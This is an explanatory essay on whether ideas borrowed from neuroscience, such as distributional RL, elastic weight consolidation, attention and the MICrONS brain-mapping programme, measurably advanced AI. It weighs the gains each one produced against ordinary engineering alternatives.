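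By that narrower measure, the Atari result is a better candidate for a discontinuity than AlexNet, since it far outperformed earlier learning methods on dozens of games at once. It is also a less certain one, because few groups had tried the task. Its main ingredients were more than 20 years old by 2013. Q-learning and convolutional networks trained with backpropagation dated from 1989, and replay from 1992. Faster chips and the recent success of deep networks in vision are more likely to explain the timing than any discovery in neuroscience.

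### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary TD learning stores one number for each state or action, the average expected reward. An action that always gives a reward of 5 therefore has the same value as one that gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind trained a network to predict the whole distribution of possible rewards. Their program divided the range of outcomes into 51 levels and estimated the probability of each. It still chose the action with the highest average, but learning the distribution gave the network more information to train on.

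Across 57 Atari games, the distributional program's median score was 178 per cent of the human score, compared with 79 per cent for DQN. But other improvements had already raised the median to 172 per cent, so the gain over the best comparable program was small. Later in 2017 Matteo Hessel and colleagues combined distributional learning with five other improvements and then removed them one at a time. Without distributional learning, the program did as well as the full version for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind.

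A related version of the method suggested looking in the brain for units that each learn a value for the same reward, with some responding more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. If the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, a unit that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles at 7.5, where the weighted good surprise, 3 × (10 − 7.5), equals the bad one, 7.5 − 0. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the units describe the spread of rewards as well as the average.

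In 2020 Dabney and colleagues, including Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, tested this idea on recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that received drops of juice in seven sizes. Each neuron had a reversal point, the drop size at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. If every neuron shared one prediction, the reversal points should have been the same apart from noise. They differed, and a neuron's reversal point in one half of the trials predicted its reversal point in the other half. Neurons with higher reversal points also responded more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones, as the theory predicted.

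Engineers were ahead again, this time by three years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020), written mostly at DeepMind, presents this kind of AI research as a source of new ideas for neuroscientists. Uchida's group had already analysed the mouse recordings and, in 2016, had emphasised how similar the neurons' responses were. The same data contained differences between the neurons, but researchers needed an algorithm from AI to see that these might be useful. This is roughly what one would expect from Gershman's argument about prior theories.

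## Borrowing from the brain in the deep learning years, 2012 to 2020

By 2017 deep networks could classify photographs and play Atari games, and DeepMind employed many neuroscientists to help work out what to build next. In a review that year, Hassabis argued that very few of the vast number of possible designs for a general AI are likely to work. He said engineers should study the human brain closely because it is the only existing proof that any design can work.

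Hassabis saw two ways neuroscience could help AI. It can suggest new algorithms and validate old ones. If an algorithm performs poorly but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to keep improving it. He was interested in the brain's goals and algorithms rather than its chemistry, and regarded resemblance to biology as a guide, not a requirement. In *AI and Neuroscience*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) called neuroscience an often overlooked contributor to recent progress, alongside new statistical methods and faster computers.

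Hassabis drew his current examples from attention, memory for single events, working memory and continual learning. Besides experience replay, he cited Atari programs that store individual experiences and repeat the action that earned the most reward in a similar situation. These programs learned faster than ordinary deep networks, mainly early in training. He also cited DeepMind's 2016 differentiable neural computer, which separates a controller from a memory store, as psychologists' models of working memory do. It could learn to find the shortest route on an underground map, but no leading language model uses this design today.

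Hassabis added that engineers sometimes drew on neuroscience without acknowledging it. This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to check, because a paper that never mentions the brain can't count against it. The designers' own accounts and the measured gains are better evidence.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns task A and then task B usually gets much worse at A, because training on B overwrites the weights it used for A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Animals mostly avoid it, and in 2009 Guang Yang and colleagues found a possible reason. When mice learned a new skill, some dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which neurons receive signals, grew larger and stayed that way while the mice learned other things. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues selectively shrank such spines, and the mice lost the skill.

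Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this into a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, it minimises

total error = error on B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the network's performance on A is to changes in weight i. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. With λ at 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the penalty if F is 10, but only 0.0125 if F is 0.1.

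The principle of protecting some connections more than others came from neuroscience, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a formula from Bayesian statistics to choose which ones to protect most. This counts as derivation, although Robert French and Nick Chater had already used a similar penalty in small networks in 2002. When Kirkpatrick's team protected every weight equally in a control experiment, the network had too little freedom left to learn task B properly, which showed that selective protection mattered.

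Their first tests used handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Earlier methods had handled only two such tasks in a row, while the new one learned a long series with a modest rise in errors. They then trained a version of DQN on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The total stayed below 1 out of a possible 10 without the penalty. Adding the penalty allowed the program to learn several of the games, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have. One likely cause was that the formula underestimated the importance of some weights, since altering weights it rated as irrelevant still lowered the score.

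In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias set a harder test, in which a network learned the ten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. With elastic weight consolidation it scored about 20 per cent, the same as with no protection. A network that also trained on generated examples of the earlier digits scored 91 per cent.

The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes elastic weight consolidation as promising but its broader usefulness as unresolved. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison, still on digits, and again found much less forgetting, with slightly worse learning of new tasks.

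Developers of large language models more often prevent forgetting by mixing older data into new training. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that this method could match retraining a language model from scratch, given a suitable schedule of learning rates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had rejected replaying old data as impractical when there are many tasks, because the number of stored examples would grow with each task.

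### Grid cells and navigation

In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group in Norway described grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat reaches any of a set of regularly spaced points on the floor, which together form a triangular grid. Many neuroscientists think these cells help an animal track its position from its own movements and work out direct routes.

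Thirteen years later, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track position in this way. The network was recurrent, meaning it carried its activity over from each moment to the next. It received the speed and turns of a simulated rat and had to predict how simulated place cells and head-direction cells would respond. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, though nobody had programmed them to.

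The team then built this network into a reinforcement learning agent that searched for goals in simulated mazes. The agent outperformed an expert human player and versions of the agent without the grid network, and it took shortcuts when doors opened. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed its performance more than silencing other units. But DeepMind had designed the mazes, so there was no earlier trend to compare the result with.

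Researchers later disputed whether training a network to track position is enough to produce grid cells. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete reported training more than 11,000 networks on this task. Most learned it, but grid patterns appeared only with particular choices about the simulated place cells that served as training targets. They argued that earlier teams had in effect built the patterns in through such choices. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published a mathematical theory of the patterns in 2019, replied that their theory already predicted which choices would produce grids.

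This dispute is mostly about what neuroscientists can learn from such networks. It also matters to engineers, because if most networks can track position without grid cells, engineers don't need them. In 2019 Erik Wijmans and colleagues, working with Facebook, trained an ordinary recurrent network for 2.5 billion steps to find its way to a given point in unfamiliar simulated buildings, and it almost always succeeded. Its task was easier in one respect, because a sensor supplied its position. Even so, later designers of navigation systems mostly relied on longer training, and grid networks did not become a standard component.

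### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton had long disliked the pooling step in convolutional networks, because it throws away information about the exact position of a feature such as a nose. He thought people perceive a shape relative to a frame of reference they impose on it, so the same figure can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond. He proposed grouping units into "capsules", which he compared to minicolumns, the narrow columns of cells in the cortex. The inspiration was loose, because neuroscientists had described columns in the 1950s but never agreed on what they compute.

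Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working version in 2017. Each capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that a feature is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. Each capsule uses its arrow to predict the arrow of a larger object. If the capsules for a nose and a mouth predict the same position and angle for a face, the network strengthens their links to the face capsule.

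On a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network misclassified 0.25 per cent of test images, compared with 0.39 per cent for a convolutional network that the team trained as a baseline. The difference was 14 images in 10,000, and other researchers had already done slightly better by combining several networks. The gain was clearer on images of two overlapping digits, where the error fell from 8.1 to 5.2 per cent. On a collection of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6 per cent, while the best convolutional networks at the time were near 3 per cent.

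In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that the procedure for strengthening links between capsules often did worse than setting the links uniformly or at random. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in the same year that capsules ran inefficiently on existing chips and software, which were optimised for more conventional networks. No leading vision system adopted capsules, and poor tools may have held them back.

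### A simulated visual cortex

The most literal borrowing came in 2020. Convolutional networks are easy to fool with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image's pixels that a person would barely notice, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues in James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT noticed that networks were harder to fool when their units responded more like neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex.

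They therefore replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed simulation of that area. The simulation had filters matched to published recordings, separate simple and complex cells like those Hubel and Wiesel had described about sixty years earlier, and random noise like that of real neurons. The table shows the share of images that three versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, classified correctly.

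| Version | Ordinary images | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| With simulated visual cortex | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Trained on adversarial images | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |

The simulated cortex tripled the network's accuracy on adversarial images but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by four points. Training on adversarial images, the usual engineering defence, gave about the same protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13 points.

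The noise did more to resist attacks than any other part, which makes it less certain that the gain depended on knowledge of the brain. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues had proved, using a purely statistical argument, that adding random noise to images and taking a majority vote protects a classifier against small attacks. The strongest defences on RobustBench, a public ranking, later came from adversarial training of larger networks. Leading image classifiers learn their first layer from data instead of using a simulated cortex.

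### Where machine attention came from

Attention is the only method on Hassabis's list that became the basis of today's leading systems. Zador and colleagues say that networks built on it were "loosely inspired by attention mechanisms in the brain". Papers from those years describe two lines of work, and this claim fits only one well.

Primates examine a scene by moving their eyes or attention from one part to another. In 2010 Hugo Larochelle and Hinton built a network that takes a series of small "glimpses" of an image, and in 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained one to choose where to look next. According to Hassabis, such networks handled cluttered scenes well and needed less computation than a network that processes the whole image. But today's large vision systems generally process the whole image.

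The line that led to the transformer began with machine translation. In the neural translation systems of early 2014, one recurrent network read a sentence and compressed it into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a second network wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences suffered because the list was no longer for fifty words than for five. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck by keeping a separate list, hⱼ, for every word of the original. Before writing each new word, the second network gives every original word a relevance score, eⱼ, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

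αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

context = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network draws mostly on the first word and a little on the others. Because the weights vary smoothly, backpropagation can train the scoring along with the rest of the network. Mnih's network had to pick one place to look, and that abrupt choice blocks the error signal, so he trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

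On English-to-French translation, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the improvement came on long sentences. More training raised the score to 28.5, still below the 33.3 of Moses, an older kind of system that pieces together stored phrases. The network with attention matched Moses only on sentences with no words outside the network's vocabulary. That same month, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google scored 34.8 by combining five larger networks without attention. Attention greatly improved one kind of network, but it did not put machine translation ahead of its trend in 2014.

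Bahdanau and colleagues cite no research on the brain. They explain the design entirely by the bottleneck, and the closest precedent they name is a 2013 program by Alex Graves that generated handwriting. Dzmitry Bahdanau gave a fuller account in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024. He was an intern with about five weeks left, and had first tried moving two cursors through the original and the translation together. Then he thought of letting the network learn where to put the cursor. He traced this idea partly to translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He called the design "RNNsearch", and Yoshua Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last drafts.

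Bahdanau could have misremembered events after ten years, but his account agrees with the paper. His memory of moving his eyes is an observation about human behaviour, though it came from his own schooldays, not from a scientific finding. He also thought that others would soon have found the idea. About six weeks after his paper, Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published a network with an external memory, the forerunner of the differentiable neural computer, that used much the same weighted average. Their paper discussed psychologists' and neuroscientists' work on working memory. So a route loosely inspired by brain research also existed, but it did not produce the translation system.

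The four works that Zador and colleagues cite for their claim support this reading. Two of them, Larochelle and Hinton's paper and a 1998 model of which parts of an image attract the eye, belong to the vision line. The third, by Kelvin Xu and colleagues (2015), describes a program that writes captions for photographs. It opens with remarks on human vision, but Xu's team adapted the program's attention mechanism from Bahdanau's. The fourth is the transformer paper. Zador and colleagues don't cite Bahdanau's paper for the claim, although Bengio co-wrote both papers.

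### The transformer's self-attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept attention and dropped the recurrent networks around it. In their design, the words of a sentence attend to one another, which they call self-attention. The network multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key and uses the results to average the values:

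Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of words, and softmax turns the scores into weights, as in Bahdanau's formula. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query, keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. The network runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel. In one example, several heads linked the word "making" to the distant phrase "more difficult", which completed its meaning.

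The team gave practical reasons for the change. A recurrent network reads a 50-word sentence in 50 successive steps, and information from the first word passes through all of them before it reaches the last. Self-attention connects any two words directly and processes all the words at once, which suits graphics chips. It also requires less computation per layer when the sentence has fewer words than there are numbers in the list representing each word, as was usually the case in translation. None of the paper's forty references is to brain research. The transformer beat the best earlier translation systems and took much less computation to train.

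Another possible link to neuroscience is Hopfield's network of 1982. Hassabis describes this kind of attention as retrieving a memory by its content, a concept that he says AI took from neuroscience through that network. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the transformer's attention formula is equivalent to one step of retrieval in an updated Hopfield network. They found this three years after the transformer was introduced, so it is convergence rather than borrowing, and the energy function in Hopfield's network had come from physics.

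### How it differs from attention in animals

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the flexible control of limited resources. In a typical experiment, an animal stares at a central point while a cue shows where something important is likely to appear. Neurons that represent the cued place usually fire 20 to 30 per cent faster, and their responses become less variable. Some of the signals that direct these changes come from the front of the brain, including an area that also controls eye movements. The visual system therefore emphasises different things depending on the animal's current task.

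Bahdanau's version has something in common with this, because the network that writes the translation selects the relevant parts of the original for each word. Self-attention has less in common with it. Lindsay points out that self-attention has no obvious controller that responds to the needs of the task, and that it removes the recurrence that brains rely on. She thinks its nearest equivalent in psychology is priming, in which earlier words change how the mind encodes later ones without any decision to select them. For example, people recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "hospital".

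Another difference is that animals use attention to avoid processing everything equally, whereas a transformer computes a score for every pair of words before it favours any of them. A passage of 1,000 words requires a million scores for each head in each layer. The transformer's weights do compete, since they must add up to 1, but only after it has computed these scores. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024), a review of the two kinds of attention, also finds that they differ in their limits on capacity and in the role of intention.

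Self-attention would also be awkward for neurons to carry out. Most neural networks multiply activity by stored weights, as synapses might, but self-attention multiplies one set of activities by another. This has no straightforward biological counterpart, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google expects neuroscientists to find such multiplication in the brain eventually, which would be another case in which engineers had the mechanism first.

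### Which gains were large and which lasted

Several of the borrowed methods produced large gains on narrow tests. With elastic weight consolidation, a single network learned several Atari games in sequence, while a network without it learned at most one. The simulated cortex tripled accuracy under attack. Both gains were measured against networks with no defence against the problem, and they shrank or disappeared in comparisons with the best alternative. None of the four methods that clearly drew on brain research became standard in leading systems or measurably broke an established trend. Tests of forgetting, maze navigation and resistance to attack were too new to have long records, so a modest jump could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have led other laboratories to adopt the method.

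Anthony Zador, who led the written case for more brain-inspired AI, had a similar experience much earlier. As a graduate student around 1990, he looked for features of real neurons that artificial networks lacked. He chose dendritic computation, the processing that may happen in a neuron's branches before signals reach the cell body. In a conference discussion, Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), he said he had concluded that it was "not the key missing ingredient" in the artificial networks of the time, though he still thought engineers could learn much from dendrites.

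Zador told the same audience that every significant advance except the transformer had come from looking closely at neuroscience. In an interview later that year, Brain Inspired's *Tony Zador* (2024), he went further and called transformers "almost a counterexample" to the successes of brain-inspired AI. The neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget, another of the 27 authors, replied on the panel that Zador's examples were 40 or 50 years old and that it would be hard to name a modern finding that was influencing AI. Elastic weight consolidation did use findings that were only one to seven years old, so the step from brain to algorithm can be quick. It has progressed slowly since then, more because of the algorithm's limits than because of any delay in borrowing from neuroscience.

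## Large projects to extract algorithms from brains, 2005 to 2025

Histories of AI mostly cover the ideas borrowed from neuroscience that worked. Judging how often such borrowing works also requires counting the failures, which are easiest to find among projects launched with the stated aim of using brain research to build better machines. The clearest example of such a project is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies.

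### The plan for MICrONS

IARPA announced the programme in January 2015 and wanted "a quantum leap in machine learning", according to Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015). Vogelstein, the programme's manager, wrote in his call for proposals, *New funding opportunity*, that neuroscientists knew a good deal about single neurons and large regions of the brain, but much less about circuits of hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons. He thought these circuits carry out the brain's algorithms, and that AI would probably need to copy them to get beyond the neural networks of the time.

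Each team started from a theory, which partly answered Gershman's objection that nobody can read an algorithm directly from brain data. All three teams thought the brain predicts what it is about to see and then corrects the prediction, an idea called analysis by synthesis, but they disagreed about how it does this. David Cox's team at Harvard thought the brain simulates the physics of a scene. Tai Sing Lee's team at Carnegie Mellon thought it assembles objects from a library of parts, and Andreas Tolias's team at Baylor College of Medicine thought it learns statistical expectations. Vogelstein said in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* that turning any such theory into a program involves millions of choices. He hoped measurements from a real brain would settle all but a few of them.

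The programme's budget was $100 million. Carnegie Mellon's share was $12 million over five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Joins IARPA Project To Reverse-Engineer Brain Algorithms* (2016). Each of the three phases was to end with a machine learning test: first judging how similar two things are, then generalising to new examples, and finally recognising an object however its appearance changes. Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* (2016) described a test due by summer 2017, in which a program would see one example of an unfamiliar object and have to find others among thousands of unlabelled images.

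David Mumford, a mathematician who had supervised Lee's doctorate, praised the plan to map the brain but told Scientific American he was "a little more skeptical" that the results would transfer to artificial networks.

### The map of a cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" as an example of something neuroscientists could not hope to get. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to producing one. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut the same piece of cortex into almost 28,000 slices, photographed most of them with electron microscopes over six months, and traced more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The map still contains errors, because people have proofread only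 some of the cells.

A main finding was that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, within and between the visual areas the team mapped. MICrONS researchers had already seen signs of such wiring rules in smaller samples by 2016, when Tolias told Quanta Magazine that the challenge was to work out "what those wiring rules mean algorithmically". The 2025 paper describes tools, cell types and principles of connection, but no new machine learning method. The map has so far benefited from AI more than it has advanced the field, since the team used convolutional networks to trace the neurons.

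### What MICrONS delivered for AI

IARPA's programme summary, *MICrONS*, reports that a "neurally informed algorithm" outperformed the state of the art for the first time in mid-2019. By the end of the programme, the teams had delivered image recognition software that handled noise better. The summary does not name the algorithm or the test, and it gives no scores for the three planned challenges.

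The published result that best fits this description came from Tolias's group. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. For every pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the brain's two responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a standard convolutional network to classify other images while also matching these similarities:

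total error = classification error + α × (arctanh S_network − arctanh S_mouse)²

Here S is the similarity of a pair, α sets how much the match with the mouse matters, and the function arctanh stretches the scale near its ends. The squared term is zero when the mouse and network similarities are equal, and about 0.35 when the similarity is 0.6 in the mouse and 0.1 in the network.

On small photographs covered with the heaviest random noise, the trained network classified about 50 per cent correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for the same network without the mouse data. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly. Shuffled mouse similarities, or similarities taken from another artificial network, helped less. The raw recordings did not give the same benefit, so the team first had to clean them up with a small convolutional network that predicted how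 each neuron would respond.

Five years later, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid at Harvard found in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) that the method could work without mouse data. Similarities in the mouse data had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple comparison of the photographs' pixels. The researchers replaced the brain data with a rule that treats two images as alike if their pixel similarity exceeds a threshold, typically 0.8, as opposites if it is below minus that threshold, and as unrelated otherwise. Networks trained this way resisted noise and one kind of adversarial attack about as well as those trained on mouse data. Both versions failed against another attack, and the pixel version did worse on corrupted images than networks trained specifically to resist attacks.

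The recordings may still count as loose inspiration, since Attias and colleagues kept the formula from the mouse study and might not have thought of it themselves. The gain also looks smaller beside ordinary engineering. In 2020 a team led by Evgenia Rusak, which included Wieland Brendel from the mouse study, simply added well-tuned random noise to the training images. Their network matched the best earlier results on a standard test of corrupted photographs.

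Other work with large brain datasets has produced similar kinds of gains. *Exploiting Large Neuroimaging Datasets to Create Connectome-Constrained Approaches* (2023) reports that a form of replay improved accuracy by more than 20 per cent when a network had to learn new categories one after another. But engineers had been using replay since Lin's work in 1992.

### Does the wiring itself help?

The 2019 result used the activity of neurons, not their connections. The consortium didn't make the wiring map public until 2021, about when the five-year programme was due to end. So by then researchers had hardly tested IARPA's central idea, that wiring maps would reveal better algorithms.

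Prasanth and Tivnan (2026), in *BioNIC*, built a small network whose layers could use only connections found in one column of the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. It correctly identified the emotion in 59.8 per cent of photographs of faces, while an ordinary convolutional network had reached 73.3 per cent on the same collection. The project was small and the two networks differed in much more than their wiring, so the gap does not show that the mouse's wiring reduced accuracy.

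A better test compares real wiring with shuffled wiring in otherwise identical networks. Researchers have done this mainly with the fruit fly, because they have a map of its whole brain. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) found that an apparent advantage for the fly's wiring changed substantially after two corrections. The first was to avoid starting every network from weights already trained on the real wiring. The second was to compare the fly's wiring with random networks in which each cell kept its original number of connections.

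*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) explains why comparisons between models with real and shuffled wiring are fragile. A wiring map shows which cells connect and through how many synapses, but not how excitable each cell is or how fast its synapses change. Modellers have to choose those values, and they often adjust them until the model with real wiring works. They then use the same values for the shuffled version, which puts it at a disadvantage.

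Liu tested this on a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with rewards. The score was the share of 60 smells the model remembered correctly. One set of real connections scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled set, whether the two versions shared their settings or had their own. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the real connections scored 0.09 lower. The model with real wiring could not learn at all at the most realistic value of one key setting, so the model itself was flawed. Other features of the wiring passed every test. For example, keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning.

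These results make it unlikely that engineers can get a strong learning algorithm just by copying a wiring diagram. They would also need measurements of how the synapses behave and change, and the map of mouse cortex lacks most of these measurements.

### Ankit Patel's explanation

Ankit Patel, who works on neuroscience and machine learning at Baylor and Rice University, took part in MICrONS. He later offered an explanation for why it had not had a bigger impact on AI, in a talk called *Neuroscience → AI* at a National Academies workshop. His title slide is dated March 25, 2023, but the year is almost certainly a mistake, because the National Academies' proceedings, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), date other talks at the same workshop to March 25, 2024.

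Patel mainly argued that building an intelligent machine does not seem to require a deep understanding of intelligence, and mostly takes more data and computing power. He cited Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation eventually beat designs based on human insight. He did not think expensive brain experiments would help much with the things engineers worry about, such as a network's layout, the error it minimises and the quality of its training data.

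Patel objected to experiments that cost millions of dollars and that researchers justify by promising better AI. He had seen "jaw-dropping claims" of this kind on grant panels and wanted funders to set a much higher bar for them. He did not object to borrowing ideas from neuroscience, because an idea costs little to test on a computer. He thought most neuroscientists should study the brain to treat disease and "leave AI out of it".

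Progress towards one of the programme's own goals supports his view. MICrONS had aimed to recognise objects from very few examples by copying the cortex. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which came close to that ability without using a brain map. After learning from 400 million captioned images from the internet, CLIP could recognise many kinds of object from their names alone, with no labelled examples. But it needed far more data than a child does, so it did not achieve the efficient learning that IARPA also wanted.

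Patel conceded that he could not prove such experiments will never help. He made an exception for very large recordings of how a brain area responds to many different stimuli, which developers could use to pretrain a vision system. He also made an exception for research on auditing AI, in which he had a stake because he ran a company that sold it. His account is also one participant's view. It better explains why AI advanced without MICrONS than why the MICrONS algorithms were weak. Their weakness may have had as much to do with the map arriving so late.

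### The Human Brain Project

Europe's Human Brain Project was larger but is a less direct test, because AI was only one of its aims. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had begun simulating a piece of rat cortex in 2005, persuaded the European Commission to back it in 2013. The project aimed to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, but it did not achieve this. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

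The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits the project with "remarkable advances" in brain-like computing, robotics and AI, as well as brain atlases and simulation tools. Viktor Jirsa, a researcher on the project, told the National Academies workshop that its key outcome was EBRAINS, a shared online infrastructure for brain data.

Its best results in machine learning were modest. In 2020 Guillaume Bellec and colleagues, funded by the project, published e-prop, a learning rule for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Each synapse keeps a record of its recent activity and changes when a learning signal arrives. Networks trained this way were almost as accurate as those trained with backpropagation on tasks such as recognising speech sounds. The rule advanced the study of how brains might learn, but it gave engineers no reason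 to replace backpropagation.

### Numenta and Vicarious

Two companies tried something similar with private money. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build machines based on his theory that the whole cortex runs one algorithm for predicting sequences. Its best-known program monitored streams of data, such as server readings, and raised an alarm when something unexpected happened. In 2017 the program scored about 70 out of 100 on a test of this skill that Numenta had designed, roughly level with one rival and well ahead of the others.

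The company later turned to efficiency. Only a small share of the brain's neurons are active at once, and most pairs of neurons have no connection. In 2021 Kevin Hunter and colleagues at Numenta imitated both features in a network that recognises spoken commands. On a programmable chip, it did the same job up to 100 times faster, with a similar saving in energy. Engineers had been deleting unneeded weights since 1989, so this saving did not depend entirely on Hawkins's theory.

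Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Vicarious raised more than $100 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, and said it would build general intelligence using principles from the brain. In 2017 its researchers described a vision system that handled outlines and surfaces separately, as the visual cortex seems to do. The system solved about two-thirds of the distorted-text puzzles that one popular service used to keep programs off websites. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat a deep network trained on about 300 times as much data.

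That was an impressive gain in data efficiency, but machines could already read such puzzles. About three years earlier, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google had reported 99.8 per cent accuracy on the hardest puzzles from the same service, using a convolutional network and a huge number of examples. Vicarious moved into warehouse robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million.

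### Neuromorphic chips

An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart, and uses much of its energy moving data between them. A neuromorphic chip instead puts small amounts of memory next to many simple processors, as the brain stores information in the synapses that use it. In many of these chips, units also send pulses only when there is information to pass on. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) say this approach could cut energy use by several orders of magnitude, but list combining such pulses with today's large models as an unsolved problem.

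The US defence research agency DARPA gave IBM about $53 million for the work that led to its TrueNorth chip in 2014. The Human Brain Project supported two machines, BrainScaleS and SpiNNaker. SpiNNaker has a million processor cores, according to EBRAINS. The table lists the savings from the best-known commercial chips separately from their capabilities.

| Chip | Energy use | Capability |
|---|---|---|
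| IBM TrueNorth, tests of 2016 | Classified 1,200 to 2,600 images a second on less than 0.3 watts | Close to the best accuracy of the time on eight collections of images and sounds |
| Intel Loihi, review of 2021 | Large savings on some specialised tasks, but little or none on ordinary deep networks | Mostly solved problems that conventional computers could already solve |
| IBM NorthPole, 2023 | 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with similar technology | Ran existing image networks |

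The networks in IBM's tests learned by backpropagation, so the brain influenced the hardware but not the learning method. NorthPole dropped the pulses and kept only the placement of memory beside the processors.

Saving energy could still lead to a gain in capability, as cheaper computation did for AlexNet. A chip that cut the cost of training by a factor of 25 might have a similar effect. But these results are for running networks that have already been trained, and the leading laboratories still train their models on graphics chips and similar processors. If neuromorphic hardware became good enough for training, forecasters would probably be able to predict some of the gain from the prices and speeds of successive chips.

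### The case for the projects

Many of the scientists involved wanted to learn about the brain and regarded better AI as a bonus. Jeffrey Lichtman, who worked with the Harvard team, told Scientific American in 2016 that whatever came out of MICrONS, "it's not a failure", because nobody had seen such a piece of brain before. Huckins reports in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI* that Dan Yamins of Stanford doubts that AI needs more guidance from neuroscience but thinks models of the brain are essential for treating its diseases. MICrONS did well as brain research, and its tools also helped other teams map the whole brain of a fly and a fragment of human cortex.

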